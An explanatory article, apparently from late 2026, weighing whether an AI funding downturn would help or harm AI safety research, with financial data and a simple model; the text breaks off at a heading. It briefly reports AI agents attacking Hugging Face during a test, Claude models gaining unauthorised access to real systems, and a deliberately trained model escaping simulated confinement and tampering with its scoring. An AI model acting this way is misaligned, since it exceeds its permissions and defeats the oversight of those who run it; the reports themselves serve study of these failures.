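# Whether an AI winter would help or harm AI safety research

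## What an AI winter is, and the state of AI funding in December 2026

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply and research shrinks. Histories of the field usually count two, which began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. A long boom followed, and it accelerated after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies' share prices fell, which made a third winter easier to imagine.

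People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether they should want an AI winter. Some hope that a long downturn would slow work on AI capabilities and give safety research time to catch up. Others expect a downturn to take away the money, people, models and public attention that safety research needs. The effect depends largely on the kind of downturn. A fall in share prices, a cut in government grants and a technical dead end affect research groups in different ways, and some do not affect a given group at all.

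### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984. That year, at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's meeting in Austin, Texas, Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott chaired a panel on whether customers, funders and the press expected too much of the field. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript.

McDermott opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large US Defense Department programme, collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work. The Japanese government abandons its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI. Every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott told the audience that "some" already called this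 condition the "AI Winter", so the panel did not coin the term. He thought even a milder version of the scenario was unlikely.

Popular retellings have simplified the story of the panel. The 2014 version of the encyclopaedia article *AI winter* describes a winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. It attributes the 1984 warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two leading AI researchers. Other retellings attribute it to Schank and John McDermott.

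The speeches do not match this account well. Minsky was not among the panellists the chair introduced. Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and feared big business instead. Companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, often with staff who had little background in the field. Schank expected that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain directly to the top of the Defense Department, and he feared this would endanger government support.

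John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw. He considered four mistaken beliefs a customer might hold: that AI systems can do more than they can, that a day's training is enough to build one, that every project will succeed, and that a finished system never errs. In each case he expected the customer to become better informed and remain willing to pay, so long as some of the systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, predicted a shake-out among companies but steady or growing government funding.

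The panel therefore disagreed about whether disappointment would lead funders to withdraw their money, the step on which a winter depends. Schank also worried that AI could enter its "dark ages" in the middle of a boom, without any loss of money. An official at the research agency had told him that the agency had more money for science than there were scientists to spend it, and Schank blamed this shortage on the large sums on offer for product development.

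### Five events that share a name

A market correction is a fall in share prices, by convention one of at least 10% from a recent peak. In November 2026, a sell-off in technology shares pushed two broad American indexes, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, past that mark, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. A correction lowers what investors think a company is worth but doesn't reduce the company's cash, so a developer with cash in hand or growing sales can go on hiring and building.

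A shortage of capital is more serious for AI companies. It begins when investors and lenders refuse them new money, or offer it only on terms they cannot afford. After the boom of the 1980s, nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM. Some corporate groups carried on under other names, much as Drew McDermott had imagined. Shortages tend to accompany corrections, because a low share price makes new shares an expensive way to raise money. But a private company can also lose its investors' support while the market is rising.

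Different people decide on public research grants and private investment, and on different schedules. Britain cut its support for university AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill's scathing 1973 report, when there was hardly an AI industry. A government can also cut grants during a commercial boom, or raise them while companies cut spending.

A stall in capabilities is a technical event in which AI systems stop improving, or stop improving at the tasks that matter. Machine translation stalled while the US government was still funding it. The government had backed the research since 1954 and ended the funding only after an official committee concluded in 1966 that machines still translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people.

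The last of the five is a deliberate slowdown, in which developers or governments decide to slow AI development while money is still available. It can be as small as one company holding back one model. In the best-known precedent, molecular biologists in 1974 held off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference the following year had agreed on safety rules. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

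Only two of these events, the shortage of capital and the cut in grants, take money from research directly. An AI winter requires at least one of them, on a large scale and for years. A correction or a stall can cause either, but need not. In a deliberate slowdown, the money is still available, though the slowdown might cause a correction if investors had paid for faster growth. At the time of the first winter, in the 1970s, governments paid for much of the research, and a few officials could do great damage to the field. In 2026 most of the money comes from companies and their investors, so a cut in grants alone would hurt universities and probably leave the largest laboratories almost untouched.

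### What safety research is, and who does it

Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, detecting when they do not, and limiting the harm. Some researchers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Others examine a model's inner workings to find out how it arrives at an answer, or test whether it could help with a cyberattack or would deceive its operators. Others design monitoring meant to catch misbehavior that training failed to prevent. People usually contrast safety research with capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, but the two overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers grew partly out of safety work, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

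Four kinds of organisation do AI safety research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams. Their staff can study unreleased models and use the company's compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. Non-profits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, depend heavily on donations. University groups rely largely on grants and train doctoral students, many of whom later work elsewhere in the field. Governments also run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading companies. Developers are the first to be affected by a fall in AI shares, and universities by a cut in grants.

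### Share prices and borrowing costs

On Friday 4 December 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed 2.36% lower at 24,187, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, contributed most to the market's fall. The table shows individual companies' losses from The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The figures for American companies are from early afternoon and may differ from the close.

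| Index or company | Change on 4 December | Time |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.47% | close |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.36% | close |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.76% | close |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −7.6% | early afternoon |
| Broadcom (chips) | −7.8% | early afternoon |
| Advanced Micro Devices (chips) | −8% | early afternoon |
| CoreWeave (rents out AI chips) | −11.8% | early afternoon |
| SoftBank (early investor in OpenAI) | −7% | close in Tokyo |

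Some of this had little to do with the demand for AI. The news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing, and the day before, members of Congress had given its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a hostile hearing. Huang is under scrutiny because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips ended up in China. But CoreWeave, Broadcom and the software and cloud company Oracle don't have those problems, and Oracle's shares sank to their lowest in more than three years. Shares in all of these companies also suffered from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, and from an older doubt about whether AI will ever earn enough to repay the spending on chips and data centres.

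Most American shares were rising that afternoon, including those of homebuilders and retailers. CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq* reported that the S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year two days earlier. After Friday's loss, it is still up 6% or 7%.

Borrowing costs may matter more than one bad Friday, because data-centre companies build with borrowed money. The ten-year US Treasury yield, the rate at which the American government borrows for ten years, was 5.01% on 4 December, after a weak jobs report pulled it down from 5.07%. Companies pay that rate plus a premium for the risk that they will default, so 5% is roughly the floor for a firm such as CoreWeave on a long loan. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point the following week. OpenAI has no rating from the main credit agencies, which can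 make its debt even more expensive, as Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) points out.

The Federal Reserve is raising rates to bring down inflation, so money for AI could become scarce even if no one loses faith in the technology. None of the speakers in 1984 described an AI winter starting this way in his opening remarks.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each and listed them on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day 17% above the offer price. On 24 November they fell to $82.78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months.

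The dip was short. By 3 December the shares stood at about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The next day, while the rest of the sector fell, they briefly reached their highest level since the debut, then slipped to a loss of 1%. Exame, which relayed a Financial Times report on 1 December, gave a market value of about $1.4 trillion, which would imply a share price below $80. That lower value probably dates from the dip, since the Journal and the Associated Press agree on the recovery.

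Reports also differ on how much the sale raised: $81 billion in the Journal, $93.5 billion in The Straits Times, and more than $100 billion in Exame. The two lower figures can be reconciled because the banks that run a share sale usually have an option to buy up to 15% more shares than the original offer. Anthropic's banks exercised theirs, and adding 15% to $81 billion gives about $93 billion. No similar adjustment explains the highest figure, so $93.5 billion is the best estimate of the gross proceeds.

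### OpenAI's funding round and revenue

OpenAI is still a private company and has had a harder time raising money this autumn. In September it was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had reduced its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors had committed about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). On 1 December the round was still open and OpenAI had given investors more time. Because the round is unfinished, $1.25 trillion is better read as an asking price, although the Journal treats it as the value set by the latest financing. OpenAI has also postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

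OpenAI's revenue is also reportedly behind the company's own targets. The Journal's sources put annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's account, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, but Reuters had itself reported $50 billion for September. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave almost the same number on the record in November.

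The September figure also fits what OpenAI told the Financial Times, that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If annualised revenue ended the quarter at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which is equivalent to $10 billion in revenue over three months. The Journal had reported the same amount for the quarter.

OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. At OpenAI's current rate of loss, $130 billion would last more than two years, though this is a rough estimate because the loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. Its larger problem is paying for the computing it has committed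 to buy by the end of the decade, which comes to around $750 billion. It has to earn or raise most of that money, and it has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026.

There is less evidence on the technology companies' own capital spending. In the last week of October, several of the largest announced figures or forecasts below analysts' estimates, according to HedgeCo.Net, which gives no amounts. Spending below an estimate can still be higher than the year before, so this points at most to slower growth. Private and public investors, meanwhile, paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic's shares and committed about $11 billion to OpenAI that autumn.

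### Which of the five has happened

AI shares have been at the centre of a market correction, but the sector does not have a general shortage of capital, since one company can sell more than $90 billion of shares in a falling market. OpenAI has faced a milder shortage, and investors have made it accept a round a third smaller and a price about a tenth lower.

The coverage of the sell-off mentions no cut in public research grants, and there has hardly been time for one, since governments mostly set those budgets annually. The financial reports also don't show that capabilities have stalled. The Journal's sources blamed OpenAI's flat sales largely on the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2, but GPT-6 had sold well in September, and one poorly received product is little evidence about the technology. OpenAI did not choose its flat revenue or its smaller funding round, and in early December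 it was preparing more models for markets such as cybersecurity. This makes a general decision to slow down unlikely, though individual companies may still have made narrower pauses.

There is no AI winter in December 2026, and a few weeks of falling prices are too short a period to establish one. If the correction does lead to a real loss of money, the most likely cause is OpenAI failing to pay for the computing it has ordered. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia, so the shortfall would spread to companies whose own finances are sound. Data centres would then be built more slowly, which would hold back other developers too. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, said in The Straits Times that less new computing capacity would slow Anthropic's development and, with it, its future revenue.

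## The case that a downturn would give safety research more time

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Erich Grunewald (2023) wrote that he would be relieved to see an AI winter, because he thought humanity was completely unprepared for AI powerful enough to transform the world. He works on AI governance and expected to lose his job if a winter came, since there would be little left to govern. He considered a winter far better than some other outcomes, though not the best he could imagine.

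Most of Grunewald's essay is a forecast. He wished for a winter but put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. He was answering William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought that AI systems were unreliable, that the computing power available for them would soon stop growing much, and that products built on them would not earn enough.

A downturn would help safety research only if it delayed dangerous systems and safety researchers could use the added time. The argument is most plausible for research that hiring more people would not speed up. It is stronger if companies with less money race each other less, and if some of the AI researchers they lay off move to safety.

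### Whether dangerous systems would arrive later

Grunewald expected that a winter, if it came, would most likely begin with a technical failure. Making models larger might stop improving them, models might remain unable to handle situations unlike those in their training data, or companies might run out of good data. Any of these would stall capabilities, which would delay dangerous systems whether or not investors then withdrew. Much of Grunewald's relief therefore comes from the stall rather than from a loss of investment.

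A winter could instead begin in the financial markets, for example if interest rates stayed high or OpenAI could not pay for the computing it has ordered. Developers would still know how to build better models and would lack only the money to do so. The length of the delay would then depend on how much of their progress had come from spending.

Developers might also make up some of the delay afterwards. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how this could happen after a deliberate pause. Chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains more advanced models, and when the pause ends, developers can use all the improvements at once. This store of unused hardware and ideas is usually called an overhang. A downturn could also produce one, though probably a smaller one, because chip designers would have less money to spend on improvements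 too.

A large fall in investment may not slow the field at all. Grunewald defined a winter as any drop of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. By his figures, corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, in the middle of the long boom. He later conceded to readers that his threshold was generous and that he could imagine transformative AI arriving within five years of such a fall.

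### Work that hiring cannot hurry

Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, gives a reason to think that safety research needs time as well as money. Some projects have what Ord, a philosopher, calls serial depth, meaning that they consist of a long series of stages, each of which must be complete before the next can begin. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If safety research is like this, each additional researcher working in parallel contributes less, and a later deadline can be worth more than a larger budget.

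Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other consideration in his essay. He did not know how many years ahead such research has to start, and the examples he found in the business literature lasted a couple of years at most. If safety research has similar chains of sequential work, a two-year delay would be enough to complete many of them, and a much longer delay would add little further benefit from serial depth.

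A recent example comes from Anthropic, which trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for succeeding at practice tasks. A badly built task, or "environment", can reward cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring its staff were producing environments faster than they could vet them, partly because a person had to rule on each one that automatic checks flagged. In April the company began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the underlying software, and the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

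Even with more reviewers, Anthropic could not easily have caught up while other staff kept adding work to review. A month-long freeze on changes let the reviewers catch up. The repair was incomplete, since reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and some flawed environments passed every check, but this was a real case in which safety work needed capabilities work to wait.

Whether a downturn would provide this kind of time depends on which researchers keep their jobs. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, a small team on a modest budget can work nearly as fast as a large one. A downturn that left such teams in place would do them little harm, and they could use every month of delay. If a team loses its funding and breaks up, the experiments stop, and whoever resumes them later must first learn what the team knew.

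### Poorer companies and laid-off researchers

Racing is expensive because a developer that fears being overtaken may start training its next model before it has finished examining the last one, and it has to pay for the chips and staff to do both. A developer short of cash might train fewer models and leave longer gaps between them, which would give its rivals less reason to hurry. If those rivals were short of cash too, no developer would have to trust the others to slow down, whereas a voluntary agreement requires that trust.

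Events in the autumn of 2026 offer little support for the idea that a downturn would give safety research more time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market listing, having just raised about $93.5 billion. By contrast, OpenAI was preparing to release more models while its revenue was flat and its funding round unfinished.

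Two companies in one season are not much evidence, and Anthropic cited security and alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend) as its reasons, not its finances. Still, a company that is missing its revenue targets needs something to sell, so it is less able to lose six weeks than a company with plenty of cash. A moderate shortage of money might therefore make companies hurry, and racing would probably decrease only if they could not pay for large training runs at all.

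Some people discussing a crash online hope that laid-off researchers would move to safety. Many of the skills transfer. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the company's targets by early summer and could return to their earlier work.

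Anthropic went on paying all its engineers, but a researcher who has been laid off needs a new employer, and safety groups may be losing money in the same downturn. Some people could live on their savings for a while, though they would still need compute for many kinds of experiment. Much of what Anthropic's engineers did was also ordinary security and reliability work, which protects a company's systems but does not necessarily make AI models behave better. A laid-off specialist in training models might have more to offer safety research than a product engineer, if someone could pay for the work.

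### How long the delay would have to be

A small calculation can combine these claims. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates.

Suppose that a downturn lasts L years and ends before AI reaches a dangerous level, here called the danger point. During the downturn, capabilities research runs at a share c of its normal speed. If c is 0.25, four years bring only one year's worth of progress, and the danger point moves back by three years. In general, it moves back by L(1 − c) years. Developers may later recover part of this delay by catching up. If u is the number of years they recover, the remaining delay is:

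L(1 − c) − u

Safety research also slows down. Suppose that it normally produces one unit of work a year and that during the downturn it runs at a share k of that level. It then loses L(1 − k) units. When the downturn ends it returns to normal, and it gains one unit for every year of remaining delay. The total amount of safety work done before the danger point therefore rises only if:

L(1 − c) − u > L(1 − k)

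This simplifies to:

L(k − c) > u

If no catch-up follows the downturn, it helps safety exactly when it slows capabilities research more than safety research. A longer downturn makes the gain or loss larger but does not change which one occurs. Safety research would slow less if laid-off researchers moved into it, and capabilities research would slow more if poorer companies raced less.

If a four-year downturn halves safety research (L = 4, k = 0.5), two years' worth of safety work is lost, and the delay has to exceed two years to make up for it. Without catch-up, capabilities research would have to run at less than half its normal speed. At 30% of normal speed, the delay would be 2.8 years, and safety research would gain 0.8 years' worth of work. Developers would erase that gain if they later made up about ten months of the delay.

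This example assumes that safety research would otherwise have stayed the same size. A young field usually grows, and a downturn can cost it the growth as well as the work. Suppose that safety research grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which is about 28% from one year to the next, and that the danger point is five years away. If a unit is a year's work at the starting level, the field will produce this much before the danger point:

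(e^(0.25 × 5) − 1) / 0.25 ≈ 9.96 units

Suppose a downturn holds the field at its starting level for four years, after which it grows again at the old rate. It produces 4 units during the downturn and needs another 5.96 to match what it would have produced in five years without one. Producing those takes about 3.65 more years. The downturn would therefore have to delay the danger point by about 2.65 years, from five years away to 7.65, for the field to get as much done beforehand.

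Although the field in this example only stops growing, it needs a longer delay than the constant-size field that lost half its output for four years. Without catch-up, capabilities research would have to run at about a third of its normal speed or less throughout the downturn.

The answer also depends heavily on what happens after the downturn. The table gives the delay needed to keep the total amount of safety work unchanged after a four-year downturn. For the growing field, the danger point again starts five years away.

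| Safety research during the downturn | Safety research afterwards | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant field, cut to half | Returns to its normal size at once | 2 years |
| Growing field, held at its starting level | Jumps to the size it would have had without the downturn | 0.75 years |
| Growing field, held at its starting level | Resumes growth from that level | 2.65 years |
| Growing field, cut to half its starting level | Resumes growth from that half | 5.4 years |

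Suppose safety research is growing, loses half its people in a four-year downturn, and has to rebuild from the half that remain. Developers would have to be delayed by 5.4 years for the field to do as much work in total as it would have done without the downturn. A four-year downturn cannot cause a delay that long, even if capabilities research stops completely. If the field could quickly rehire the people it lost, and also recruit those it would have added in the meantime, a delay of about 1.2 years would be enough. The argument that a downturn would give safety research more time therefore depends as much on whether the field suffers a lasting loss as on how long developers are delayed.

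Measuring research by the total amount of work ignores how much of it must be done in sequence. For a chain of experiments that a few people can carry out by themselves, the number of years matters more than the total, so a downturn could help even if the total falls. The total is a better measure for work that can be spread among many people, such as testing a model for thousands of possible faults.

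### Whether early or late safety work is worth more

The calculation treats a unit of safety work as equally valuable regardless of when someone does it. Ord argued that its value can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the kind of work. He compared planners to nearsighted people. Someone who spends ten years on one danger from AI may find that a different danger was more serious, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have had if done later.

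Other work is better done early. Ord's examples include setting the direction of a field, acquiring skills, improving organisations and recruiting people. He said an hour spent building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of work later. He thought early research on specific problems was also useful when it helped with these things, for instance by showing which risks were credible or by attracting academics.

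He was writing in 2014, when the median expert in a survey gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Researchers in 2026 can examine systems much closer to the ones he was concerned about, so they have less reason to put off specific research. His argument for growing the field early still counts against a downturn. The growing field needed such a long delay because recruitment stopped for four years.

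Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a further reason to prefer early work. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and if it arrives soon, only the work done by then can help. He argues that people may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that the same uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work on AI, not only individual choices.

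This uncertainty makes a downturn a risky way to gain time. Safety groups would lose money and staff early, while the delay might be short or never come. If capabilities research continued at nearly its old speed, safety researchers would have lost several years of work when they most needed it.

Bostrom places the most valuable period for safety research much later, when developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but have not yet deployed it widely. Until AGI exists, he argues, researchers can study its forerunners and develop theories, but they cannot test their methods on AGI itself, and he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways in which it fails and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He supposes that progress would be very rapid for some weeks or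 months and fairly rapid for about another year, then slow to the earlier pace for several years and finally to almost nothing.

In most of Bostrom's models, the best course is to pause for months or a few years after AGI becomes available. In many of them, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would. An AI winter in the next few years would instead lengthen the approach to AGI, when Bostrom expects safety research to go more slowly, without lengthening the period afterward.

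Catch-up could even make the later period shorter. During a downturn, developers make only cL years' worth of progress, while safety researchers do kL units of work. The gain of L(k − c) therefore consists entirely of work on the models of that time. When developers catch up, they pass more quickly through the stages that follow, and safety researchers lose u units of work on systems closer to the danger point. If each of those later units is worth w of the earlier ones, the condition for a benefit becomes:

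L(k − c) > wu

In the four-year downturn described earlier, safety research runs at half its normal level and capabilities research at 30%, so safety researchers gain 0.8 units of work on early models. If developers then make up six months of the delay, safety researchers lose 0.5 units of late work, which still leaves them ahead if early and late work are worth the same. If late work is worth twice as much, the loss is equivalent to 1 unit of early work and the downturn has done harm. People who believe in a safety windfall therefore have more reason than others to worry about catch-up.

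Bostrom's preference for speed rests partly on a moral assumption that many people concerned with AI risk reject. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it immediately would kill everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as:

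(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true of any risk below about 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says he set aside a planned analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that a full judgement would have to include other factors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

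The safety windfall does not depend on Bostrom's moral assumption. Someone who wanted to wait a century for safer AI could still agree that researchers learn fastest when they have the real system to study. But Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress himself to explore their implications, and nobody can measure them before such a system exists.

### Slowing down while money is available

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked for extra time that would not depend on a downturn. He wrote in September that if slowing down gave the world "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable, and researchers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company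 Hugging Face during a test that summer.

He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

Anthropic had published an example two weeks earlier. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated confinement, attacked simulated outside systems and interfered with how it was scored. None of the other models tested behaved as badly. Researchers could not have learned this from a model too weak to attempt such attacks.

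If Amodei is right, AI has already reached a stage at which extra time is useful, well before the AGI in Bostrom's models. That would also strengthen the case for a downturn, because researchers would have longer to study the AI models of 2026. But they would need to keep their jobs, their access to those models and enough compute to run experiments.

A deliberate slowdown is better suited to preserving these. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei would use the time for: more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Developers would keep training models and earning money, and could pay more people to do this work, so k in the calculation would be at least 1. If capabilities research ran at half speed for two years while safety research continued as normal, safety research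 would gain one year's worth of work. To achieve the same gain, a four-year downturn that halved the speed of safety research would have to cut capabilities research to a quarter of its normal speed, and developers would have to be kept from catching up afterwards.

The slowdowns so far have been much smaller. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic postponed pretraining mainly to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would take nearly nine such delays to add up to a year.

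One company's delay may also do little for the field, because developers that continue at full speed can still reach the danger point at the same time as before. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the field, which requires coordination between governments and industry. Its decisions to reassign engineers and postpone pretraining are the first kind. They can make Anthropic's own models safer, and the company can publish what it learns, but they do not give researchers elsewhere an extra year.

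Amodei has proposed a way to slow the whole field. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support in September, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. The companies are still far from agreeing on a limit to the pace of development. They may need government support to coordinate legally, and a downturn might make that support easier or harder to get.

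The main advantage of a downturn as a source of time is that it would require no such agreement. It could slow even companies whose managers had no intention of slowing down. But a developer that depends on new investment would have to cut back sooner than one with government backing or a profitable parent company, such as Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. A winter confined to American capital markets would raise the same problem. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a coordinated slowdown, since it would let Anthropic keep its place among the leading developers.

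Companies that slow down deliberately can choose when to do it. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models. The wait is short, but it comes when a new system is available to study, which is when Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest. A downturn begins when investors lose confidence or credit becomes too expensive, and that could be years before the systems that most need study exist.

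Extra time and staff can also go to the wrong problem. Anthropic's security effort in the spring of 2026 improved protection of its own systems but largely overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on its models. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic, which still had its staff and money, then spent several more weeks correcting this.

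## The case that a downturn would weaken safety research

Many people who work on AI risk expect a downturn to weaken safety research, even if it delays dangerous systems. The worry has circulated since at least 2024 in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members fund or do safety research. They accept that a crash would slow AI somewhat, since start-ups without revenue would fail and other companies would have less to invest. But the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI, and a shortage of money would not change that aim, though it might delay AGI from 2030 to 2040. One member guessed in 2024 that if AI share prices halved, transformative AI might be delayed by a couple of years.

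People who think a downturn would weaken safety research expect the losses to outweigh the benefit of delaying AI progress. Donors who hold AI shares would have less to give, and companies might cut their responsible-AI teams, as several did in 2022 and 2023. Critics would accuse people who had warned about powerful AI of alarmism, and lawmakers would feel less urgency. These problems could reinforce one another, because cancelled projects and hostile press coverage lower morale, and low morale leads to public quarrels that attract more hostile coverage.

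If a crash means that powerful AI is further away, the near-term danger has also fallen, which partly offsets the damage to safety research. There would be no such offset if AI shares fell only because customers adopted the technology more slowly than investors hoped.

### Access to the strongest models

A downturn would weaken the research itself to the extent that it needs the strongest models. Much of it does, because weaker models may be unable to deceive anyone, as Amodei said of the models of 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

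For example, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic looked for the cause in its production models, the ones it offers to customers. Its researchers could not identify a single root cause, but they found that biased reasoning had become less common in production models over time and suspected that newer training environments were responsible. Outsiders cannot inspect those environments, even if they can question the released model.

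Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules because its set-up is faulty.

Some studies need models that companies don't release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents correct the behaviour of an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Only Anthropic could provide that copy. If a company in financial trouble stopped training new models, or closed the team that studied them, researchers elsewhere could not take over the work.

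Outside researchers also depend on companies' willingness to give them access. Anthropic recently gave six of them the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Supervising them takes staff time, and a company looking for savings could easily end such an arrangement.

Plenty of safety research needs neither frontier models nor much compute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how a plan for automating safety research could fail, which takes no frontier model. Interpretability researchers often work on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and some of their results are useful in practice. For example, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study made models harder to trick partly by editing the internal direction that governs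 whether a model refuses a request. Policy research needs even less compute. For these groups, the main threat from a downturn is the loss of salaries.

A slower supply of new models would help some research. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to help assess whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because developers have more powerful models by the time such long trials end. If new models came out less often, the results would stay relevant for longer.

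Researchers could also keep studying existing models. They would mainly lose access to newer ones, which would arrive more slowly anyway. The loss would be most serious if companies kept improving their models but gave fewer outside researchers access to them, or employed fewer safety researchers themselves.

### Research done by AI agents

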